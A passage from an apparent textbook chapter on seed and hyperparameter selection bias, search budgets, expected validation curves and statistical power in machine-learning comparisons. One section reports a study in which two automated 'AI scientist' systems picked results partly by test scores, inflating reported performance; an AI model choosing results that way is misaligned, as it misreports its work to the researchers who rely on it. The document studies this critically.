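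Guan (2018), in *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error*, gives an example of how this can distort a comparison. Method A has one setting to tune, and its best model has a validation error of 0.10. Method B has five, and its best model's validation error is 0.06. B may still be worse on new data, because its larger search had more chances to find a model that happened to suit the validation set.

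Guan also proposes a correction for researchers who cannot spare a separate test set. It splits the validation data in half, finds the best model on each half, and measures how much that model's error rises on the other half. Suppose the model that wins on the first half has an error of 6.0% there and 7.5% on the second, while the model that wins on the second half has 5.8% there and 7.1% on the first. The average rise is 1.4 points. The full validation set is twice as large as each half, so its bias should be smaller by a factor of √2, which gives 1.0 point. The second model has the lower error on the full set, 6.45%, so the corrected estimate is about 7.4%. The method needs no retraining, but its proof assumes that the models divide cleanly into good ones and clearly worse ones.

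### Shortcuts that look harmless

Choosing hyperparameters can bias a score through the same mechanism as picking the luckiest run. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each and adjusted a classifier's hyperparameters on each dataset, step by step, to reduce its cross-validation error. On average, the cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because the later adjustments fitted chance patterns in the 64 examples.

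Having more settings to adjust often made this worse. On 13 standard datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that has one scale setting for all inputs with a version that has a separate setting for each input. The flexible version gives the same results as the simple one when all its scales are equal, so with ideal settings it could never do worse. But on heart-disease data it misclassified 22.8% of test examples, compared with 16.7% for the simple version, despite scoring better on the criterion used to choose the settings.

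Cawley and Talbot then examined a shortcut that many researchers used on these datasets. Each dataset came with a set of random splits into training and test data, usually 100. To save computation, researchers chose hyperparameters on the first five splits and used the median values for all the splits. This gives the classifier two unfair advantages. Some of the examples used for tuning are later used as test examples, and the median of five choices is more reliable than the single choice that a user with one dataset would have to make. When Cawley and Talbot repeated the experiment on artificial data with no overlap, they found that the second advantage alone caused a bias.

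The bias was large enough to produce a spurious significant difference. Three classifiers did not differ significantly when each was tuned separately on every split. When the shortcut was used for one classifier and the full procedure for the other two, the first scored significantly better than both.

Using the shortcut for every method would not make the comparison fair either. It helped one classifier significantly more than another on five of the 13 datasets and never significantly less. In another experiment, the shortcut helped most when the procedure for choosing settings was noisiest, so it hid the weakness of the least reliable procedure.

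Another common shortcut is to choose the settings once on all the data and then cross-validate with them. This lowered the measured error on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, and the bias was often about as large as the typical difference between competing methods. Cawley and Talbot recommend treating selection as part of training and repeating it from scratch on every split. The same applies to seeds. If a researcher uses all the data to find a good seed and then cross-validates with it, the test parts have already influenced the choice.

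### Cherry-picked seeds on 2,047 datasets

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured how much a researcher can gain by trying several seeds and reporting the best result. The study covers 2,047 binary classification datasets, mostly from the public collection OpenML. Roth scored classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random positive example above a random negative one.

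In one experiment, reporting the best of ten seeds instead of the mean raised the AUC by 0.045 on average, and raised it on 92% of datasets. In another, on 1,965 datasets, doing so raised the AUC by only 0.016 for random forests and not at all for logistic regression.

Logistic regression, a simple classifier, shows zero inflation because its training problem has one best solution and every seed leads to it, leaving no variation to select from. Random forests do vary between seeds, because chance decides which examples and inputs each tree uses. Their inflation grew with the number of seeds almost exactly as the formula for the best of n predicts. The last column of this table is the expected maximum multiplied by a standard deviation of 0.0104, which was chosen to fit.

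| Seeds tried | Measured inflation, random forests | Expected maximum × 0.0104 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

An inflation of 0.045 from ten seeds would need a standard deviation of 0.045 / 1.54 = 0.029, nearly three times as large. Roth does not reconcile the two results or name the algorithm behind the larger one. The larger result cannot be an average over random forests and logistic regression, because the average of 0.016 and zero is 0.008. Either the first experiment used a much less stable algorithm, or its seeds affected more than just the training.

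The data split is the most likely reason for the larger spread in the first experiment. In the second experiment, the split must have stayed the same for all seeds, or logistic regression's scores would have varied too. If the first experiment drew a new split with every seed, we would expect a larger spread. On the gamma-ray data discussed earlier, a random forest's scores also varied far more across splits than across model seeds. Roth had not released the raw results when the paper appeared, so this explanation remains a guess. The safer figure for the effect of a lucky training seed alone is 0.016, which applies to random forests and not to neural networks, which Roth did not test.

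The inflation shrinks as datasets grow. When Roth repeated the best-of-ten experiment on samples of different sizes, the inflation fell from 0.137 with 50 examples to 0.056 with 1,000 and 0.005 with 10,000. More examples make each score less noisy, so picking the best run benefits less from chance. Larger training sets probably also make the models from different seeds more alike.

Roth concludes that seed inflation vanishes by 5,000 examples, but the evidence for that threshold is weak. If the noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an inflation of 0.059 at 2,000 examples should fall to about 0.037 at 5,000, but the measured value was 0.007. The datasets also changed between these two sizes, from 239 with at least 2,000 rows to 152 with at least 10,000, which may explain part of the drop.

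Choosing between configurations differs from choosing between seeds, because some configurations suit a dataset better than others and a large test set identifies them correctly. Roth used the test score to pick the best of ten configurations, which included random forests, logistic regression and single decision trees. Its advantage over a configuration picked at random was still 0.035 at 100,000 examples, and at that size most of the advantage came from real differences rather than luck. Separating the two relies on Roth's assumption that seeds differ only by luck, which the study does not test.

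### Is this testing on the training data?

Weng (2021), in *Data Deletions in AI Papers in Science since 2015*, accuses a long list of published papers of selective reporting and asks for their retraction. He argues that researchers train many networks from different seeds, report the luckiest and hide the rest, which amounts to testing on the training data. He compares this to a lottery scheme whose inventor advertises a $1 million win but conceals having bought two million tickets at $1 each, even though the winning numbers are no more likely to win the next draw.

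When researchers pick a run by its test score and report that score, it is too high because the test examples helped determine which weights they published, even though those examples were not used to adjust the weights. Similarly, if researchers pick a run by its validation score, that score is too high as an estimate of performance on new data.

It does not apply to a paper that picks a run on validation data and reports its score on an untouched test set. That score is an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's performance, but readers may mistake it for the score of a typical run, so the paper must state the number of runs and the rule for choosing among them. Weng treats validation-set and test-set selection alike, and his claim that the winner should be only average on new data describes the special case in which ρ is zero. The claim is nearly true of Jordan's CIFAR-10 classifiers but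 false for the larger BERT, where the best run is also better than average on new data.

Some of his evidence is also weak. He suspects that the test set was used to select one well-known image classifier, partly because its test error of 15.3% was lower than its validation error of 15.4%. With 100,000 test images and 50,000 validation images, the difference between the two errors has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so a difference of 0.1 points is unremarkable even without any selection. He also argues that readers may reasonably assume that a paper used the test set for selection if it doesn't say how selection was done. Such an omission is a good reason to demand disclosure, but it doesn't prove misconduct.

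Weng's proposed protocol is more useful than his accusations. Researchers would select networks without using the test set, then test every network they trained, including those that failed validation. They would report the average, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and quartiles of the test results. Weng wants the average as the main result because a typical customer lacks the resources to train many networks and discard the bad ones. His reasoning holds for the email filter that retrains for each user, but not for a team that sells one finished model, because the team discards the bad networks before selling.

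*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 ways to make results look better, including the "golden seed", which means training with many seeds and keeping the best. It classifies this as something researchers do not do by accident. Picard's concern about unintended searches, mentioned earlier, suggests that they can. Neither work measures how common the practice is.

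### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Companies can do the same with finished products. On the website Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous language models, and the votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that an undisclosed policy allowed some companies to test several models there privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied.

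In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a lead of that size means winning about 64% of votes. In an experiment on the real site, the researchers found that submitting several private variants could give a systematic advantage even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

Luck probably accounts for only part of the simulated gain. If the variants' scores are roughly normal, a gain of 100 points from ten variants implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. A model with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a rating error of about 6 points, so picking the best of ten identical models with that many votes would yield a gain of about 10 points. The rest would have to come from real differences between variants or from ratings based on far fewer votes. Releasing the best of ten different models gives users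 a better product, but the ranking is still unfair because a competitor without access to private testing must enter whichever model it has.

### Automated researchers

Programs that run their own experiments, like human researchers, must choose which result to report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which use language models to carry out research projects. Each system produces several candidate results and selects one to report with a built-in scoring step. The study ran this step 200 times for each system and recorded how the chosen candidate ranked.

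Both systems favored candidates with high test scores, even when another candidate had better training and validation scores. The study compared their choices with those in a control set using Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. The values were 0.39 for one system and 0.66 for the other, and neither difference is plausibly due to chance. These figures measure how strongly test scores influenced the choice, but not how much the reported results were inflated, which would also depend on the number of candidates and the noise in their scores.

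Selection on test scores is fairly simple to prevent in automated systems, because the developer can withhold the scores until the program has committed to one candidate. For human researchers, Roth recommends, and is developing, software that allows only one evaluation on each test set. A determined cheat could still start again with a new copy of the data, but the software would prevent accidental selection, in which a researcher looks at the test score after every small change.

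## Giving every method the same search budget

A researcher who proposes a new method has usually trained it dozens of times while adjusting its hyperparameters. The older method, the baseline, may get a single run with its default settings. The comparison is then between the best of many runs and a single run, so the new method will usually win even if it is no better than the baseline.

Default settings can be poor. Koster and Sigrist (2026), in *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting*, tuned tree-boosting, which combines many small decision trees, on 59 datasets. The defaults often gave very inaccurate models, and accurate tuning typically took more than 100 trials, each a training run with one combination of settings. Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, report that a program's defaults sometimes do worse than random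 settings.

A comparison with unequal search budgets can still be valid if the method with the smaller budget wins. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Show Your Work* that giving that method more trials would not change the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, the advantage could come from the method or the extra tuning. Their example is a language model that Melis and colleagues (2018) tuned for 1,500 trials. A new method that beats it after 100 trials is better at those budgets, but one that loses after 100 trials may only need more tuning.

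Readers can rarely tell whether the methods in a paper had the same search budget. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. Of these, 74% reported the best settings found, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

### Trials, computation or money

The simplest rule gives every method the same number of trials, which works well if all trials take about the same computing time, but often they don't. Dodge and colleagues compared two classifiers that rate the sentiment of a sentence on a five-point scale. Logistic regression trained in 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, while a convolutional neural network took 39 seconds on a GPU. If each method gets 50 trials, the network uses 25 times as much computing time. In the time the network takes to try ten settings, logistic regression could try 250. If GPU time is also more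 expensive per hour, an equal money budget would allow logistic regression even more trials.

Two studies of another sentiment task came to different conclusions because they measured the budget differently. Both compared GloVe, which represents each word by a fixed list of numbers, with ELMo, a language model that computes a word's representation from the whole sentence. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, gave both the same number of trials, and ELMo was always more accurate. Dodge and colleagues gave both the same amount of time. A run took 27 minutes with GloVe and 114 minutes with ELMo, so a two-hour budget allowed four GloVe runs but one ELMo run. GloVe worked better for budgets under two hours, and ELMo for budgets from about six hours to one day. At ten days, a slower version that also retrained ELMo itself worked best.

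The right measure of a search budget depends on what the user will run out of first, such as time for a researcher with one machine or money for a company renting machines. The number of trials matters most when someone has to set up and check each one by hand. A paper that reports the number of trials, the average time per trial and the hardware lets readers convert between trials, time and money.

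Clock time is the least reliable measure, because it depends on what else the machine is doing. Eggensperger and colleagues describe a published comparison of two automatic tuning programs, GGA++ and SMAC, in which a faulty script failed to stop SMAC's unsuccessful runs. These continued in the background and slowed the machine down, so SMAC got less done within the same time limit. Counting training steps avoids this problem. It also helps with programs such as Hyperband, whose trials differ in length because it stops weak ones early. Koster and Sigrist allowed Hyperband about 129,000 training steps, close to the maximum of 135,000 for the other programs they tested.

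Even with equal computation, one method can have an advantage if its search covers a better range of settings. Suppose good settings fill 5% of the range. By the formula for restarts, a 95% chance of finding one takes 59 trials. If experience lets the researcher cut the range in half without losing any good settings, the same chance takes only 29. Researchers have learned good ranges for popular methods over years of use, and nobody counts that work in the budget. Dodge and colleagues conclude that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, and concentrate on better reporting.

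### A curve over budgets

Since the winner can change with the budget, Dodge and colleagues propose plotting results for many budgets at once. Their measure, expected validation performance, is the average best validation score that a search of n trials would reach:

E[max(V₁, …, Vₙ)]

Here V₁ to Vₙ are the validation scores of n independent trials with randomly drawn settings. Researchers can estimate the whole curve from one search of m trials, with no further training. They sort the scores from worst to best and average them using the weights from the previous section, which Bajgar and colleagues applied to the test scores of selected runs. Because the weights here apply to validation scores, the curve overestimates test performance. The formula also requires independent trials, so it doesn't apply to search programs that use earlier results to choose the next settings.

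Suppose a researcher runs five trials of each of two methods. The baseline scores 80, 81, 82, 82 and 83, and the new method scores 70, 74, 78, 84 and 86. (These figures are invented.) For two trials, the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so the new method's expected best is

(70 + 3 × 74 + 5 × 78 + 7 × 84 + 9 × 86) / 25 = 81.8

| Trials | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.6 | 78.4 |
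| 2 | 82.2 | 81.8 |
| 3 | 82.4 | 83.4 |
| 4 | 82.6 | 84.3 |
| 5 | 82.7 | 84.8 |

The curves cross between two and three trials. A researcher who can run only two is better off with the baseline, even though the new method has the highest score.

Suppose a run takes one hour with the baseline and two hours with the new method. Four hours is enough for four baseline trials or two of the new method, and the baseline then leads by 82.6 to 81.8. If both methods got the same number of trials, the new method would be ahead by the third. If the new method also needs a machine that costs four times as much per hour, one of its trials costs as much as eight baseline trials.

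Dodge and colleagues found a similar crossing in their sentiment experiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for up to ten trials, and the neural network had the higher one beyond that. After 50 trials each, the best scores were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. If a paper reported only these two numbers, the network would look like the better choice for every reader, including those with time for only five trials.

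### A dispute about the estimate

Tang and colleagues proved that the estimate is too low on average for any budget of more than one trial, unless all scores are the same. The weights describe drawing n trials with replacement, so the same trial can come up twice, and a draw of five may contain only three or four different trials. Tang and colleagues remove the bias by drawing without replacement. The score in position j then has the weight

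C(j−1, n−1) / C(m, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the invented example, this raises the two-trial estimates to 82.3 for the baseline and 82.6 for the new method, so the new method is already ahead at two trials. The correction adds 0.8 points to the new method but only 0.1 to the baseline, because the new method's scores are more spread out. The bias therefore works against methods that are hard to tune.

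One simulation was based on real tuning results for two document classifiers, with 25 trials per method. Because of the bias, the average estimate for budgets of 20 to 25 trials put the simpler network ahead, although the other was actually better.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accept the proof but defend their formula. The unbiased estimate varies more from one search to the next, and its mean squared error was higher in their simulation. They also ran 100 trials of each of two text classifiers to determine which was better, then repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 trials. The wrong classifier came out ahead more often with the unbiased estimate than with the original one.

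That test covered only the full budget, where n equals m. There, the unbiased formula returns the best score, so the experiment mainly shows that comparing best scores is unreliable. When m is much larger than n, repeated draws are rare and the two formulas give nearly the same result. Running many more trials than the budget of interest is therefore safer than relying on either formula when n is close to m.

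### How far to trust a crossing

Even an unbiased estimate of a curve can be badly wrong, because it depends on which settings the search happened to draw. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, sampled 25 trials for each of the same two document classifiers. The curves crossed at 20 trials under the original formula and at 13 under the unbiased one. In a second sample of 25 trials, they did not cross under either formula.

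Researchers usually express this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which resamples the observed trials. This works badly for the best score because no resample can contain a score higher than the best one observed. Tang and colleagues found that, for a budget of 20 trials, even with 50 observed trials, bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time.

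Lourie and colleagues construct bands that contain the whole true curve with the stated probability. They use the median best score instead of the mean, and proceed as follows:

1. Sort the m scores. For the score in position j, the chance that a new trial scores no higher is unknown, but its uncertainty follows a known distribution, Beta(j, m+1−j), whatever the method.
2. Use these distributions to set lower and upper limits on that chance at every observed score, wide enough that all the limits hold together with, say, 80% probability.
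3. Raise the limits to the power n, which turns them into limits for the best of n trials.
4. Find the score at which each limit reaches one half. These scores are the edges of the band for the median.

The bands require more data than most researchers collect. By definition, the best of n trials has a 50% chance of falling below the median best of n. If a researcher collects m trials, the chance that all of them fall below that median is (1/2)^(m/n). When m equals n, this is 50%, so the data give little information about how high the median could be. In their experiments, Lourie and colleagues needed about 6.25 times as many trials as the budget of interest to get a useful upper limit at 80% confidence. At that ratio, the chance that every trial falls below the median is about 1.3%.

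Large differences are still easy to establish. With 48 trials each, the bands for the language model DeBERTaV3 and its predecessor did not overlap. Lourie and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the newer model is better.

In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) learn more from the same number of trials by assuming that, near the best settings, the error is a bowl-shaped (quadratic) surface plus normally distributed noise from the seed. Without the noise, the chance that a random trial comes within a distance d of the best possible score is proportional to d^(γ/2), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Halving the remaining gap then takes about 2^(γ/2) times as many trials, which is twice as many if γ is 2 and four times as many if γ is 4.

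The model closely fitted 1,024 trials in each of three tasks. From 48 trials, it gave useful bands for budgets beyond 48, while the earlier bands were uninformative after about eight. However, the researcher has to judge by eye where the bowl shape begins, and the quality of the bands depends on that judgment.

### Rankings that changed with tuning

SciTail is a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Khot and colleagues (2018), who created it, compared four models and found that their own, DGEM, performed best. Dodge and colleagues tuned all four with random search. The average search reached the published score after two trials for a simple word-overlap model and after 20 for DGEM. With a large budget, every model did much better than its published score. The leading model changed with the budget, though the neural networks had similar scores. DGEM's published lead may therefore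 be partly due to better tuning. Dodge and colleagues had to choose the search ranges themselves because the original paper did not report them, and other ranges could give different results.

Some re-examinations of record results have found no clear winner, including a large comparison of image generators by Lucic and colleagues (2018). Bouthillier and colleagues list recommender systems, network pruning and metric learning (learning to measure similarity) as fields where conclusions changed once researchers properly accounted for factors such as tuning.

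Tuning also affected estimates of how to divide computation between a larger language model and more training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow much faster than the amount of data, and developers trained several large models on too little text as a result. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite later work that traced the disagreement to several experimental choices, including whether researchers tuned hyperparameters separately for each model size.

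Their own experiments show why small models are especially easy to misjudge. Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% among models with 134 million. A 95% chance of finding at least one such setting therefore takes 37 trials for the small model and ten for the large one. They could not reliably fit any formula relating model size to loss with four or 16 trials per size, but they could fit an accurate one with 256.

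Lourie and colleagues then compared transformers whose layers for rescaling the network's internal numbers come before each main computation with those whose layers come after. The original transformer put them after ("post-norm"), but most later ones put them before ("pre-norm"). The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. They ran 384 pre-norm trials and 1,151 post-norm trials at three model sizes. Most of the extra post-norm trials used small models, so post-norm had three times as many trials but only about 18% more computation.

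Pre-norm performed better at the sizes tested despite its smaller search budget, so unequal tuning does not explain its lead. Post-norm was also harder to tune, and even more trials might have helped it. The evidence is less clear for much larger models, because post-norm eventually overtakes pre-norm under one way of extrapolating the curves.

### Is the seed another setting to tune?

A search budget that covers trying different learning rates could also cover trying different seeds, and Bethard argues that it should. He considers the seed a hyperparameter like any other because it can affect the score. A researcher who fixes it arbitrarily will underestimate what the method can do, just as one who never tunes the learning rate will.

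To see how researchers use seeds, he read 85 language-processing papers from 2015 to 2021 and assigned each to one of five uses.

| Use of seeds | Bethard's verdict | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several models | Safe | 12 |
| Combining several models | Safe | 13 |
| Measuring sensitivity to the seed | Safe | 12 |
| Fixing a single seed | Risky | 24 |
| Varying only the seed to compare methods | Risky | 24 |

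By this count, 48 of the 85 papers (56%) made risky use of seeds, with no sign of improvement over the years. Bethard thinks the true share is higher, because his search found only papers that mention seeds, and those that don't mention them probably fixed one. His count treats comparing methods over several seeds as risky. A reader who approves of that practice would count only the 24 papers with a single fixed seed, or 28%.

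The analogy between choosing a seed and choosing a learning rate is weak. A good learning rate usually works on similar data, and slightly different rates give similar results. One seed's good result does not help predict the next seed's result, or how the same seed will do in another library or a network of another size. Bajgar and colleagues' correlations between validation and test scores, given in the previous section, also show that a good seed can lose most of its advantage on new examples, while good hyperparameters keep most of theirs.

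Bethard's advice to try several seeds suits a team that will use one trained model unchanged. The runs used to try seeds then count towards the search budget, and the competing method should get as many runs. For a method that users will retrain, an average over seeds is a better guide to what they can expect.

Varying all the hyperparameters at random, as Bethard recommends for comparing whole methods, includes many settings that no user would keep. Poor settings can also exaggerate the effect of the seed. When Lourie and colleagues retrained an image classifier 128 times with each of eight settings, scores varied more between seeds for the worst settings than for the good ones, which had a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points.

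### Settings that suit only one seed

Tuning can favor a lucky seed even when nobody tries to choose one. If every trial uses the same seed, the search may find settings that work well only with that seed's random choices.

Eggensperger and colleagues demonstrated this with Saps, a program that solves logical formulas by randomized search. They used SMAC to tune Saps on one formula, so that only the seeds differed between tuning and testing. SMAC scored each setting by its average number of search steps over one, ten or 100 fixed seeds, and they then tested the chosen settings on 1,000 new seeds. Tuning on one seed gave the best results on that seed, but the chosen settings did poorly on the new ones. Tuning on ten or 100 seeds was slower, but the settings generalized better. SMAC's standard procedure, which tries promising settings on more seeds, was fast and gave the best results on new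 seeds.

The effect is probably smaller for a stable classifier than for a solver, whose running time can vary enormously between seeds. It could be large for models that sometimes fail to train, such as BERT on small datasets. Eggensperger and colleagues expect choosing the seed itself to make the problem worse. They acknowledge it could help if all future work used the same seed, but think the risk of misuse outweighs the benefit.

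### Repeating the search or tuning once

A search is random, so the most thorough way to evaluate a tuned method is to repeat the whole search. Bouthillier and colleagues compare two ways to estimate a method's average score from k repetitions. The ideal way draws a new data split and new seeds and retunes the hyperparameters for each repetition. The other way takes less compute because it tunes once and keeps those settings for all k repetitions, while varying the other random choices.

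If a search takes 200 trials, 100 ideal repetitions, each with its own search, need about 20,000 training runs, while searching once and reusing the chosen hyperparameters needs about 300. In the reported experiments, 100 repetitions took 1,070 hours with a new search each time and 21 hours with a single search.

The cheap estimate is less accurate because its repetitions are not independent. If the single search happened to find poor settings, all k scores will be too low, and averaging them will not correct this. Let σ² be the variance of one score and ρ the average correlation between the scores. The variance of their mean is

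σ²/k + ((k−1)/k) × ρσ²

If k repetitions each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k)ρσ². The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρσ². With a correlation of 0.5, the mean of 100 repetitions has a variance of 0.505σ², slightly more than the 0.5σ² from two independent repetitions.

Bouthillier and colleagues tested a common practice, varying only the initial weights between runs. Even on the task where this worked best, 100 runs gave an estimate only about as accurate as two ideal runs would. All the runs used the same data split, data order and hyperparameters, so repeating them could not average out any luck in those choices.

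Varying only the data split was equivalent to two to ten ideal repetitions, depending on the task, while varying everything except the hyperparameters was equivalent to two to 100. Varying everything except the hyperparameters required no more computation than varying the initial weights alone, so a researcher with enough compute for only one search should still draw a new split, data order and set of initial weights for every run that follows.

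## How many seeds are enough to call a difference real

After giving two methods comparable tuning, a researcher can train each several times and compare their average scores. The number of runs needed depends on how much scores vary between runs and how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. They also accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two equally good methods.

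### A formula for the number of runs

Suppose each method gets n runs, both methods' scores have a standard deviation of σ, and the true averages differ by δ. The gap between the two observed averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

1. If the methods are equally good, the observed gap lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5% of the time. The researcher therefore declares a difference only when the gap is larger than that.
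2. If the true difference is δ, the observed gap varies around δ. It exceeds the threshold 80% of the time if δ lies 0.84 standard errors above the threshold.
3. So δ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, or 2.80 × σ√(2/n).

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16(σ/δ)²

A difference as large as σ takes 16 runs per method, and a difference half as large takes 63.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models by reinforcement learning, applies this formula with a σ of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99. Verma concludes that most small gains reported in this field, which are usually based on one to three seeds, would not hold up. That conclusion follows only where σ is about 5 points. For Jordan's fully trained image classifiers, where σ was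 0.15 points, a 2-point gain would be obvious from one run of each method.

The σ in the formula is the spread between seeds. Verma warns against confusing it with the fluctuation between saved copies of one run or the noise from a short test. Reducing σ also reduces the number of seeds needed. In Verma's experiments, a version of the model with 4-bit weights had about a third of the spread of the 16-bit version, so it needed about 7 seeds instead of 56.

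### What three or five runs can detect

The formula treats σ as known, but researchers usually estimate it from the same few runs. The t-distribution corrects for this by raising the threshold. With five runs per method, the gap must exceed 2.31 standard errors instead of 1.96, and with three runs it must exceed 2.78.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated how often such tests succeed. The table's last three columns give their results for normally distributed scores, except the bottom right entry, which follows from the row above it. The second column comes from the t-distribution.

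| Runs per method | Difference detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting σ/2 | Chance of detecting σ | Chance of detecting 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1σ | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 2.0σ | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 1.3σ | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 0.9σ | 34% | 86% | over 99% |

With three runs per method, a test detects a true difference of σ/2 about as often as it finds a difference where none exists. Significant results from so few runs also tend to overstate the difference. With five runs per method, the observed gap must reach about 1.5σ to be significant, which is roughly three times a true difference of σ/2.

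More runs can settle a ranking that is unclear after three. *CRAX* (2026), a reinforcement-learning benchmark, found that with three seeds the methods' confidence bands overlapped for most of training. The average interval narrowed from about 90% at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five, and the paper concludes that further seeds help little on most tasks. But whether five seeds are enough depends on how far apart the methods are, because an interval of 22% is too wide to distinguish two methods that differ by 5%.

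### Estimating σ from a pilot

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) shows how to use a small pilot to plan a comparison. In the pilot, two versions of a reinforcement-learning method were each trained five times on a simulated running robot. Their average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large between equally good methods, was 0.1.

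They calculated that five runs had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of this size, and that ten runs would reduce this to 19%. Those figures fit a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. The usual two-sided test would need about 13 runs. With ten runs each, the gap was 1,633 and the p-value was 0.0037.

Pilots often give a poor estimate of σ because they have so few runs. About one in six five-run pilots underestimates σ by 40% or more. In one of Colas and colleagues' examples, an error of that size leads a researcher to plan 7 runs when the comparison needs 17. They recommend 20 runs for the pilot, but few teams training large models can do that many. An earlier paper that lists the score of every seed for a similar model can provide an estimate with less compute.

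The researcher should also fix the number of seeds in advance. Someone who keeps adding seeds and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 will declare a difference between equally good methods more than 5% of the time.

### What pairing saves

By the earlier formula for the variance of a difference, a correlation of ρ between paired runs with equal spread reduces the requirement to

n ≈ 16(1 − ρ)(σ/δ)²

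A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed. To detect a difference of σ, that means 8 runs instead of 16, or about 10 after the small-sample correction.

In the invented example from the first table, A leads B by 0.5 points on average. If that were the true difference, detecting it would take about 126 unpaired runs per method but only about 53 pairs.

Pairing can slightly reduce a test's power when there are only five runs and the correlation between paired results is close to zero. With five runs, a paired test estimates the spread from only five differences, which raises the threshold from 2.31 to 2.78 standard errors. Bouthillier and colleagues advise researchers to pair when in doubt, saying that it cannot hurt, which is nearly true with many runs.

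Even with pairing, detecting small differences takes many seeds. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared agents with and without memory in a simulated grid world. Detecting a gap of 5 percentage points would take 43 paired seeds, while the pilot's three seeds were enough to detect only a gap of about 20 points. Testing each trained agent three times instead of once reduces the number of seeds needed only from 43 to 36. This implies that about three quarters of the variance came from real differences between trained agents, so more retesting could not bring the number much below 33.

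Scoring each run only as a success or failure discards information about how well it did, so a comparison needs more seeds. In the same study, detecting a 10-point difference in the share of seeds that learned a task would take 93 seeds, and detecting a 5-point difference would take 369.

### Which test to use, and when each one fails

Welch's t-test divides the gap between two averages by its standard error, and allows the methods to have different spreads. For the invented methods A and B, the gap of 0.5 points is 0.56 standard errors, well below the threshold for significance of about 2.6. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −1.8 to 2.8 points, so either method could be well ahead, and the test result is not evidence that they are equal.

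Colas and colleagues tried six statistical tests on scores drawn from normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions, and on 192 real runs each of two reinforcement-learning methods. They recommend Welch's test as the most reliable. Its false-positive rate still reached about 10% when one method's scores were skewed, so they suggest a stricter significance level, such as 1%, in doubtful cases. At that level, detecting a difference of σ requires about 23 runs instead of 16.

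A valid test will still sometimes find a difference where none exists. In their 2018 paper, Colas and colleagues compared two methods that were actually the same program, using five seeds for each, and got a p-value of 0.031.

The bootstrap makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It resamples each method's scores and recalculates the gap thousands of times, and the difference counts as significant if the middle 95% of those gaps excludes zero. With few runs, it produces too many false positives, because resampled scores vary less than new runs would and the procedure has no small-sample correction. With five runs per method, the effective threshold falls from 2.31 standard errors to about 1.75, which two equally good methods with normal scores exceed about 12% of the time. Colas and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of about 10% on real runs. In the robot pilot described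 above, the bootstrap found a significant difference in the same ten scores where Welch's test found none. Colas and colleagues advised using the bootstrap only with 20 or more runs, and in 2019 they raised the minimum to 50.

The Mann-Whitney test ranks all the scores together and checks whether one method's runs tend to rank higher. With three runs of each method, the ranks can be divided between the methods in 20 ways. Even if every run of A beats every run of B, the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, so the test can never find a difference at the 5% level. With more runs, it can be the best choice for skewed scores. In Colas and colleagues' simulation of two equally skewed methods with 20 runs each, it detected a difference of σ/2 63% of the time, compared with 40% for Welch's test.

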